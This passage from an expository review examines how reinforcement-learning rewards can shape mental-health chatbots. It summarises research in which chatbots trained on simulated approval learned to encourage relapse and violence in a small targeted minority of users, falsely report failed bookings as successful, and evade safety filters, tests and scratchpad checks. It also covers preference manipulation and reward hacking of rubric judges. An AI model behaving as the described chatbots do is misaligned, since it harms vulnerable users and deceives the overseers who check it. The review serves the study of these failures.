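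This correction reduces the app's confidence in its top-ranked message but doesn't change which message that is, because every message has three ratings and so every estimate shrinks by the same fraction. To change the top-ranked message, the app would have to pull each message's estimate towards that message's average rating among other users. This can disadvantage an unusual person. If most users are mildly anxious, a severely anxious newcomer will receive messages that suit mild anxiety until they have provided enough ratings of their own.

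People also change while the app is learning about them. In another simulation by Tomkins and colleagues, users began to respond badly to suggestions in their seventh week. By the tenth week, for the last group to enrol, the fully pooled algorithm was still sending suggestions 44% of the time and the separate models 59%. A version that gave more weight to recent data sent them 6% of the time. But giving old ratings less weight leaves the app with fewer to average, so some of the noise returns.

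### Accommodating a symptom

No amount of averaging helps when the pattern the app has found is real. Reassurance does relieve anxiety, for an evening.

Clinicians know this problem best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive fears, for example about contamination, and carry out rituals that briefly relieve them. Asking for reassurance can be such a ritual. The relief makes the person more likely to ask again (negative reinforcement). Reassurance also interferes with exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, in which patients face what they fear without performing the ritual. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) sets out the theory that patients learn from the gap between the disaster they predicted and what actually happens. Someone who is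 reassured straight away never finds out that they could have managed without reassurance.

Relatives often supply the answer. This is a form of *family accommodation*, the things relatives do to spare the person distress, such as giving reassurance, helping with rituals, speaking for an anxious child or letting them skip a party. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, cites studies in which more than 88% of relatives did this, mostly to reduce the patient's distress or anger. In a typical exchange from a case report on a teenager with autism and OCD, the mother tells the therapist that she says things like "don't worry". The teenager says that this sometimes helps but "it doesn't last too long", and the questions then start again.

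The evidence that accommodation makes people worse is suggestive but not conclusive. More accommodation goes with more severe symptoms in children with OCD, according to *Pediatric obsessive–compulsive disorder as a developmental disorder of cognitive–emotional control*. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* notes that accommodation falls when treatment involving the family succeeds. Both findings would also appear if sicker children demanded more help. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, found that people with more severe OCD took more care over how they sought reassurance, but this too is a correlation. The argument that accommodation causes harm therefore depends largely on the account of how exposure works.

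An RL system could reproduce accommodation without anyone intending it. Relatives accommodate because it reduces distress, and many mood rewards measure a fall in distress. An app that learns from the evening ratings will therefore tend to offer reassurance and suggest avoidance, as relatives do. Pooling data across users would speed this up, since reassurance probably relieves most anxious people.

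The outcome also depends on whether designers reward a good mood or an improvement in mood. Suppose a chatbot asks for a distress rating from 0 to 10 before and after each conversation and is rewarded by the drop between them. A worry raises the person's distress from 3 to 7, and reassurance brings it back to 3, for a reward of 4. A few hours later, another worry raises it to 7 again. If the person returns five times a day, the chatbot receives a daily reward of 20, but it receives nothing once the person recovers and stops worrying. A higher discount factor, which favoured exposure in the previous section's example, makes this reward more dangerous because it gives more weight to the rewards from future worries. The formula for rewarding changes in a health score avoids this problem only because it also subtracts for deterioration between conversations.

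Relatives who give reassurance eventually get tired, refuse or join in the treatment, but chatbots may lack these limits. Zaboski and colleagues argue that the effect of reassurance depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much it costs and how often the person can ask. A chatbot can answer at once, for little or nothing, as often as the person likes, and the person can rephrase the question until the answer fits. They present this as a hypothesis, and no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one person whose heavy use included reassurance-seeking, but a single case cannot establish cause. Zaboski and colleagues also expect the effect to be weaker in compulsive hair-pulling and skin-picking,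 where relief comes mainly from the act itself. They do not recommend a chatbot that never answers, because patients need some support, and deciding how much takes clinical judgement.

### Changing what the person wants

Accommodation can leave a person's goals intact. For example, many people with OCD hate their rituals and want to be rid of them. But a system can also change a person's goals, and the person may then approve of what it does.

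*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of RL to people whose moods and preferences change. It writes the reward as R_θ(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything in their mind that affects how they judge the action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as s. The same action can therefore earn a different reward from the same person a month later, so designers have to decide which θ to use when evaluating actions.

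Their main example is Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. At first, he values each step with them at −100 and each step without them at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the values Bob gives each step at the time. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system shows him conspiracy theories.

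The sum may not make sense, because it treats a point from the old Bob as equal to a point from the new one. Philosophers dispute that assumption, and Carroll and colleagues leave the question open. A mood app that adds up a patient's ratings over several months makes the same assumption, although a 7 after treatment may not mean what it meant before.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can reinforce unhealthy ones, although the system then gains nothing by making the person easier to please. In the paper's example, developers learn a reward model from the current preferences of a user called Charlie, then train a therapy chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise that reward over the long term. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

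A fixed reward can make the system oppose a person's change of mind as well as ignore it, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, and he later loses interest, the best policy under the old reward is to renew his interest in conspiracy theories. Learning a new reward model every few months may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again. If the socially anxious person says at the outset that they prefer to stay in, the app would try to discourage a new interest in parties.

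The paper compares eight objectives, and each has a flaw that matters for therapy.

| Objective | Who judges the system's actions | Possible problem in therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | The system can shape its own judge, and earlier objections count for nothing |
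| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in unhealthy preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them to change beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Rules out helpful changes of mind as well |
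| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Quick relief still wins, and the system cannot plan a course of exposure |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, all of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Current methods resemble several of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise engagement to the real-time objective, and the usual training of chatbots on human preferences to the final one, because people judge a reply after its flattery or persuasion may already have swayed them. The chatbot comparison is loose, since most of the people who rate replies in training are not the eventual users.

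The design by Keerthana and Gupta, described earlier, includes the person's feelings in the state, which helps the system predict how someone will react. Including feelings does not settle whose judgement should set the reward. If the reward at each step depends on how the person feels at that step, the system is maximising real-time reward, which gives it an incentive to change the person.

Changing the planning horizon does not settle it either. For simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, real-time reward will favour causing the change once the horizon is long enough. Short horizons have their own dangers, as with clickbait, which pays off immediately and costs the user's trust later. A designer who lengthens the horizon so that the app will recommend exposure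 therefore also gives it time to profit from changing the patient. (A system with many users may also learn which of them are easiest to influence, a possibility that simulation experiments have examined.)

These deliberately tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but they cannot show how often a real chatbot would change someone's preferences, or by how much.

### When influence is the purpose

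Therapy is supposed to change people. A patient who finishes treatment for social anxiety should want and fear different things, and judge an invitation differently. Influencing a patient is therefore not a fault in itself.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once a nudge gets her exercising, she feels energetic and wants more nudges, even on days when she will be tired and object to them. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each one after that. Yet most people would object to what happens to Bob and feel more sympathetic towards Diana's trainer. The same numbers would also fit an app that coaxes an anxious person into company, or one that persuades them that they are happier alone. A general rule based only on the numbers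 must treat all these cases alike.

One reply is that the description leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information and express it as rewards. There are several proposals for what to add.

One approach, which the paper uses to define influence, is to compare the person with how they would have developed without the system. This comparison can detect a change but cannot show whether the change is good, and successful treatment by definition changes how the person would have developed untreated. The baseline is also hard to specify. A walking app can send nothing, but it is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot in the middle of a conversation.

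ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among the acceptable policies, it chooses one that no alternative could improve on for one version without being worse for another. This would rule out converting Bob, but it would also leave Diana on the couch, because her tired self objects. ParetoUD might work better in therapy than Diana's example suggests, because many patients who dread exposure still want to recover, so their anxious selves could approve of the whole course of treatment. Whether the reward reflects this wish depends on how the developers learned it, since evening ratings would record only the dread.

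Another approach is to optimise for what the person would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial. This allows for the possibility that a depressed or frightened person may misjudge their own interests. But nobody can put a patient into that state to collect ratings, so developers or clinicians would have to guess what the patient would want. If they are confident in their guess, they may use it to justify overruling the patient. Optimising for the preferences of one version of a person can even change the person so that they no longer have those preferences. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates the life after an assistant helps him become one.

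Designers should also judge the system's methods and rule out deceit, manipulation and coercion, but that would not be enough. "Staying in tonight is fine" is neither a lie nor a threat, yet a year of such messages could still narrow someone's life.

The last proposal is to ask people how they want to change. Philosophers call such wishes meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues can express these only indirectly in their mathematics, and they suggest letting a person rate the move from one cognitive state to another. Therapy normally begins in a similar way, with patient and therapist agreeing on goals. Someone starting exposure treatment could tell a chatbot which fears they want to lose and ask it not to reassure them about those.

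The difficulty comes when the same person begs for reassurance at midnight. In a similar case that opens the paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to help her order some. If the assistant always follows the first instruction, it has the lock-in problem of initial reward. If it always gives way, it acts on her latest craving. A therapist could hold to the agreement that night and discuss it at the next session, when the patient is calmer and can change it. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should decide. An app that copied the therapist would still have to tell a symptom from a genuine change of mind, and a mood rating does not contain that information.

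## Simulation experiments: chatbots rewarded by simulated users' approval or mood

The examples of Bob and Diana show that a reward can favour exploiting a person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, were the first to show that a real chatbot can find such a strategy, even one already trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained chatbots on the approval of users played by other language models, since doing the same with patients would be unethical.

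### Training on simulated approval

In the therapy experiment, each simulated user describes one of 12 problems, such as gambling, smoking, overspending, social isolation or violence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 77,000 of these users, each with an opening message and a profile that covers their job, history, typical thoughts and character traits. The chatbot, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sees the profile as notes from earlier sessions and writes one reply. Another copy of Llama then rates the reply from 1 to 10 as the user would.

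The rater's instructions state what the user wants. In the overspending scenarios, some users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and others want it to tell them not to. Williams and colleagues call the first group "gameable" because harmful replies can win their approval. The experiment therefore assumes that such people exist and tests how training on their ratings affects the chatbot.

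In each round of training, the researchers treat the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated chatbot then talks to new users, and the cycle repeats until the average rating stops rising. Each therapy conversation ends after one reply, so any harm that emerges does not depend on long-term planning.

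In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable. The chatbot's replies were almost all appropriate to begin with, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In one conversation, a chef who has given up heroin after an overdose is nervous about a food critic's visit and asks about taking a small dose. The chatbot says it's proud of him and calls this a great idea. In another, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of selling medicines from work, and the chatbot calls the plan clever.

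The other three settings produced related behaviour:

- **Advice on a risky choice.** Users are unsure whether to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection probably wouldn't matter much. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.
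- **Booking tickets.** The booking tool always fails, and users can't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Political questions.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily a current model would learn the same habits.

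### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who consult a therapy chatbot about gambling probably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate replies to nearly everyone else.

In one example, a chatbot responds to two versions of a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife. The message and history are identical, but the notes describe one version as receptive to feedback about his anger and the other as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible. The chatbot offers to explore the causes of the first man's stress, but tells the second that his staff and family are to blame and that he should yell at them more.

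The average ratings show how the chatbot could please both groups:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Suppose a chatbot could not tell gameable users from the others and had to either behave as it did before training or be harmful to everyone. Harmful behaviour raises the rating by 4.3 points for each gameable user and lowers it by 5.4 for each of the others, so it raises the average only if the gameable share *p* satisfies 4.3*p* > 5.4(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed about 56%. A chatbot that can recognise gameable users can raise its average rating by harming only them, however few they are, because its ratings from the others stay the same.

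A developer might not notice this. In the same figures, when 2% of users are gameable, training raises the average rating across all users from about 6.7 to 7.1. Roughly nine tenths of that increase comes from ordinary users, who get slightly better replies. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a gameable user.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues tested for sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a different one, and whether it praised an argument or poem more when the user said they liked it. They also measured how often the model completed sentences in a toxic way. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The test questions contain nothing to suggest a gullible user, so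 they don't trigger the behaviour.

### How the chatbot recognised them

Notes that describe someone as gullible make it easy for the chatbot to identify gameable users, but real users don't come with such a label. Williams and colleagues removed it in follow-up experiments. In one, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the label. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

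In another follow-up, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer which group a user belonged to as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who never wanted encouragement.

Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results show that the chatbot can learn from cues that seem unrelated to vulnerability, but don't show that it could use them to find a 2% minority. A commercial assistant with a memory of past sessions would have far more information about a user than a favourite colour. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) has since reported similar targeting in a separate training set-up, so the result is less likely to depend on a detail of the original code.

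### Remedies that failed or backfired

To keep the chatbot safe while it learned from users, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer. For example, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts was 12% for the original model and 4% for the chatbot with added safety data.

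*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adapted three of the four settings, including therapy, and found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the setting is designed. A remedy that works in one simulation may therefore increase harm in another.

Williams and colleagues also tried using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they could count as thumbs-up examples. They tested versions that gave the model a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

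In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained. One user was a truck driver who smoked to stay alert. After filtering, the chatbot told him that smoking was a necessity in his job and that its role was to support him, not to change his habits. Each sentence of this reply might pass for empathy, but the reply resembles the accommodation that relatives of anxious people provide.

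In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to discourage users from booking, for instance by suggesting that a ballet might be too slow for them. The filter missed much of this even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. Users would probably find the discouragement harder to detect than a false confirmation, which they eventually discover when they have no ticket.

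Asking the chatbot to reason before replying did not help either. The researchers gave a trained chatbot a private scratchpad and told it to examine its motives. It argued that a gameable user who was three days clean of methamphetamine could keep his job only by taking the drug. It planned to warn an otherwise identical user about relapse if he was open to other ways of managing stress. In an extreme test, the chatbot was told in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. The reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's wellbeing, so someone checking it for openly malicious intentions would usually find none. The reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

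### RLVER: training on a simulated mood

Williams and colleagues chose their settings to see whether harm would emerge. Wang and colleagues at Tencent used a similar setup to make a chatbot more empathetic. Their method, RLVER, rewards the chatbot based on the simulated user's mood instead of their approval.

The simulated users come from a system called SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), which is unrelated to the *SAGE* paper on tuning prompts. A language model creates a character from three everyday remarks and a personality type. It then writes a story about the character's trouble and gives the character one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting practical advice or sincere praise. The story also specifies which kinds of reply will improve or worsen the character's mood.

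After each reply from the chatbot, the model playing the character answers a fixed series of questions: what the chatbot was trying to express, whether that fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message in a matching tone. The conversation ends when the score reaches the maximum of 100 and the character says goodbye, when it falls to the minimum and the character gives up, or after ten turns at most. The final score determines the chatbot's reward.

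Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. Its average final score on 100 new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and a version trained without this step reached 61.7. Mathematical ability hardly changed.

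The chatbot became much better at pleasing the simulated users, and its benchmark score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. But the benchmark uses the same simulator as the training, with the same eight intentions and, by default, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, playing the users. The score is therefore the training reward on new examples, and it doesn't measure how well that reward matches what real people need.

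One of the team's experiments suggests how much the score depends on the simulator. They built more demanding characters, who hide their intentions and respond well only to replies that address those intentions. The chatbot that had scored 79.2 with the ordinary characters scored 59.6 with the demanding ones. In a sample of supportive replies given to both kinds of character, 52% improved the ordinary characters' mood and 33% improved the demanding characters' mood. The ordinary characters sometimes responded to general encouragement even when it missed what they wanted.

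Training with stricter simulated users did not solve this. A chatbot trained with the demanding characters scored only 44.7 when tested with them, lower than the one trained with the ordinary characters. Wang and colleagues think strict users give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train with simulated users who are easy to please.

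### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The term "verifiable rewards" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. Wang and colleagues call their score verifiable because the simulator follows set reasoning steps to derive it from the character's persona, intentions and conversation, and records the reasons. They also call it deterministic, meaning the same conversation should produce the same score.

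These properties are useful. A developer who finds a surprising score can read the character's supposed thoughts, which is impossible with a reward model that outputs only a number. But a score can be repeatable and still wrong. A score in mathematics can be checked against a fact, but the character has no feelings apart from those the model writes, so people can only check whether the score fits a script about an invented person, and even that takes judgement.

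Some outside evidence supports the score. Wang and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship, and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. But as in the diabetes simulations, the correlation may not hold once a chatbot is trained to maximise the score.

Rewarding the chatbot for users' mood might fail with some of the simulated users' hidden intentions. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, users believe they did nothing wrong and want the chatbot to agree, so their mood depends on its agreement, whether or not they are right. In another 132 scenarios, users want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what happened. Flattering every user would therefore not earn the highest reward, but the chatbot has to guess what each user wants.

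*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* tested what training does when the chatbot can't see what users want. The chatbot becomes more willing to endorse everyone, including people at fault, instead of singling out users who want validation. It remains just as able to tell who is at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot sides with 80% of blameless users and 20% of those at fault. If its threshold for taking the user's side drops while its ability to distinguish the two groups stays the same, the figures might become 94% and 44%. Hiding information about users therefore prevents targeting but spreads a milder form of the harm.

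RLVER's analysis is consistent with such a shift but doesn't establish it. During training, the chatbot used much more praise and "deep empathy", while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. However, their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to make up. They checked that the chatbot was not simply earning higher scores with longer replies, but that check would not detect flattery.

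The chatbot may also learn to encourage closeness, because its instructions are to improve its friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". The reward does not measure closeness directly, and characters leave once they are fully satisfied, so the chatbot gains nothing by prolonging a conversation that has gone well. But the instructions influence which replies it tries, and training strengthens the ones that raise the score. If characters who feel warmer towards the chatbot also tend to be in a better mood, it will learn to encourage that warmth. For a socially anxious person, a close relationship with a chatbot could replace the friends they are afraid to ring.

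Wang and colleagues tested emotional support, small talk, mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and had a language model grade skills such as insight and adapting to the user's style. They did not measure safety or lasting benefit. None of the tests covers how the chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts, delusions or requests to approve a relapse. (TherapyGym, which also trains with simulated patients, does penalise some safety failures.) No human users took part in training, and the score covers only what happens during the conversation.

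### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues did not test real users either. They argue that their result matters if even a small minority of people reward harmful replies, as someone in the middle of a craving plausibly might. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That is evidence that real feedback can teach a model to mislead, although the tasks were factual questions and programming, with much lower stakes than therapy.

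Simulated users can also behave differently from people in ways that affect the result. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users in conversations with personalised models. The simulated users were more sycophantic towards the model and more interested in a relationship with it from the start. In the human conversations, sycophancy rose gently, with the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforcing each other. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become less so in its next reply.

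A simulation could therefore exaggerate how readily people flatter a chatbot or grow attached to it, and also miss the gradual mutual escalation that *Technological folie à deux* describes. The differences between simulated and real users may also grow as a conversation continues, so they probably matter more for RLVER's longer conversations than for the one-reply therapy experiment. In that experiment, the main uncertainty is how people would rate the reply.

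Better simulators may help. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing simulators overlook the psychological mechanisms behind what people say. They used 516 psychotherapy cases to build more than 18,000 profiles, each with a network showing how psychological factors influence one another in that person. They then rewarded a simulator for producing conversations from which the network could be reconstructed. In automatic tests, its simulated users behaved more diversely than those of earlier patient simulators and still fitted their profiles. It also exposed safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and simulated vulnerable users.

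A network of this kind could include a link from reassurance tonight to stronger anxiety next week, so that a chatbot would lose reward for reassuring users too much. RLVER's simulator has no such link. Designers would have to choose the link's strength, but nobody has measured how much reassurance from a chatbot affects later anxiety.

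## Simulation experiments: chatbots rewarded by clinical rating scales

Developers can also reward a chatbot for what clinicians regard as good practice, whether or not it pleases the user. A *rubric reward* does this by having a language model score simulated conversations on a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. Suggesting that the socially anxious person spend half an hour at a party may lower that night's mood rating, but a supervisor would give credit for the suggestion right away. The chatbot can be rewarded before the benefit appears because the scale already reflects the clinical knowledge that exposure helps.

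A good reward then requires a scale that measures things that help patients and a model that applies it roughly as a clinician would.

### Training on a therapist's scorecard

TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues' Stanford system, uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. This scale is specific to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients test frightening beliefs and change the habits that maintain them. It rates each of 11 skills, such as agreeing on an agenda, understanding the patient and setting homework, from 0 to 6.

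Two CBT-trained practitioners scored 116 simulated conversations. They agreed too little on two of the skills, both central to CBT, so the reward excludes them. These are guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions, and the application of CBT techniques.

The reward for a conversation *d* is

R(d) = s₁/6 + s₂/6 + … + s₉/6 − 0.1v,

where s₁ to s₉ are the marks for the nine remaining skills and *v* is the number of safety failures, from 0 to 4. The possible failures are giving medication advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily life. The reward can therefore range from −0.4 to 9.

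Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the conversations during training. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 between two experts rating the same conversation, so the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Experts also disagree when they rate human therapists. A 1986 study found that the scale's reliability was 0.59.

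Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model held four conversations with each simulated patient, and the algorithm made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the better-scoring ones. Training took less than four and a half hours and cost about $700. The two practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

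The untrained model mostly offered comfort. One patient was torn between trusting people and staying guarded, and the model told the patient to stay with the feeling without trying to fix it. The trained model pointed out the patient's habit of assuming the worst and suggested a small experiment in trust, such as writing down one observation a day. RLVER's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to praise more.

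Some of the improvement probably came from weak original instructions, which told the model little more than to be a professional CBT therapist and keep its replies colloquial and concise. The researchers used an automatic method to write better instructions without changing the model, and Claude's average mark across all 11 skills rose from 0.20 to 0.47. RL raised it to 0.61, so better instructions alone achieved about two thirds of the gain.

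### Learning therapy or learning the judge

Because Claude supplied the reward, the chatbot might have learned to satisfy Claude's preferences rather than to provide good therapy. Huang and colleagues therefore had other raters compare the two versions. Two language models from other companies and an outside clinician all gave the trained version higher marks. The clinician rated ten conversations from each version without knowing which was which, and gave averages of 0.69 for the trained version and 0.19 for the other. The researchers also inserted CBT jargon into 320 conversations. This more than tripled the number of technical phrases but barely changed Claude's average mark, from 0.232 to 0.228. Adding jargon, the crudest form of reward hacking, would therefore fail, though subtler forms might still emerge in training.

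The two skills that the reward omitted also improved. With simulated patients not used in training, Claude's mark for guided discovery rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict a decline, but its assumptions probably don't hold here. The training run was short, and a chatbot that asks better questions probably earns marks for several skills at once.

A comparison with human clinicians is harder to interpret. Claude marked 133 counselling sessions led by clinicians. The sessions that the data set's creators had labelled high-quality averaged 0.41, and those labelled low-quality averaged 0.13, so the marks evidently distinguish good sessions from bad ones. The trained chatbot scored 0.61, well above the good human sessions, but a small model is unlikely to have become a better therapist than those clinicians after an afternoon of training. Those clinicians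 scored only 0.16 for setting an agenda and 0.14 for homework. A session can help someone without either, so the scale may partly measure how closely a conversation follows the form of CBT.

Claude also rated the trained chatbot's safety more leniently than the experts did. Both put the failure rate at 0.38 before training, but after training Claude put it at 0.13 and the experts at 0.20. With only 20 conversations per version, this gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if training had shifted the chatbot toward failures that Claude tends to miss.

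### What a safety failure costs

TherapyGym's formula subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each safety failure and adds 1/6 for each extra point on a single skill. If the chatbot gains a point for keeping to the agenda by ignoring a hint of suicide, its reward therefore rises by about 0.067. Committing all four safety failures in one conversation lowers the reward by only 0.4, which three extra skill points would more than offset.

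The penalty nevertheless appears to have worked. By Claude's count, the failure rate was 0.38 before training, 0.43 after training without the penalty, and 0.13 after training with it. Rewarding skill alone therefore made the chatbot slightly less safe, while its therapy scores more than tripled. Without the penalty, it failed to address a crisis in about 70% of conversations. The version trained with the penalty also scored slightly higher on skill, so safety and skill did not conflict much here.

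A small penalty can have a large effect because the algorithm compares the four conversations with the same patient and scales the differences in reward by their spread. If all four are equally skilled and one ignores a crisis, the 0.1 penalty is the only difference, and training pushes strongly against that conversation. The penalty fails if the unsafe conversation scores even one point higher for skill.

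Huang and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.1 after trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. They report that the two larger penalties often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training. The choice thus reflects training stability rather than a clinical judgement about how bad it is to miss a crisis.

Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the formula. The untrained model scored about 1.4 per conversation for its skills, and its average of 1.5 failures would have subtracted only 0.3 at a penalty of 0.2. A caption in the paper describes the reward as an average. If the code averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, each failure would subtract more reward than five points on one skill would add, which would explain both the instability and the strong effect of the penalty. A developer who copied the published formula might then get a much weaker safeguard.

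The reward used to train the medical chatbot *Doctor-R1* includes a safety veto. A language model marks each reply on eight qualities from −5 to 5, and the reward is normally a weighted average of these marks, scaled to run from −1 to 1. If the safety mark is negative, however, the reward is −1 whatever the other marks are. Without this rule, a reply with the worst possible safety mark and perfect marks for everything else would earn 0.68. In a test of 500 cases, the number of unsafe replies rose from four (0.8%) to nine (1.8%) when the veto was removed, but these numbers are too small to be sure that the veto caused the difference.

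### A psychiatric interview

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a rubric reward with human clinicians on a larger scale. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a patient's first assessment, which involves taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, proposing a plan and deciding how urgently the person needs care. The chatbot practised mostly on 48,243 invented psychiatric cases, along with cases from general medicine. The simulated patients revealed some facts only if the chatbot asked the right question or earned their trust.

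The penalties are far larger than TherapyGym's. Recommending a dangerous treatment subtracts 3 points, which cancels out the 3 points for a perfect clinical score. Missing a warning sign subtracts 2, and underestimating the urgency subtracts 1.5. But when several related failures occur together, only the largest penalty counts. A chatbot that loses 1.5 points for omitting a critical question loses nothing further for underestimating the urgency, apart from some marks in the clinical score.

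In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked to the trained and untrained versions on separate occasions, without knowing which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists, also blinded, scored the transcripts. Both versions had the same detailed instructions, so better instructions cannot explain the gain.

The psychiatrists scored the trained version higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios. They rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained version. Its average for clinical skills rose from 2.32 to 3.04 out of 5, where 3 means "satisfactory". The actors reported that it followed 82% of the items on a checklist of good communication, up from 65%.

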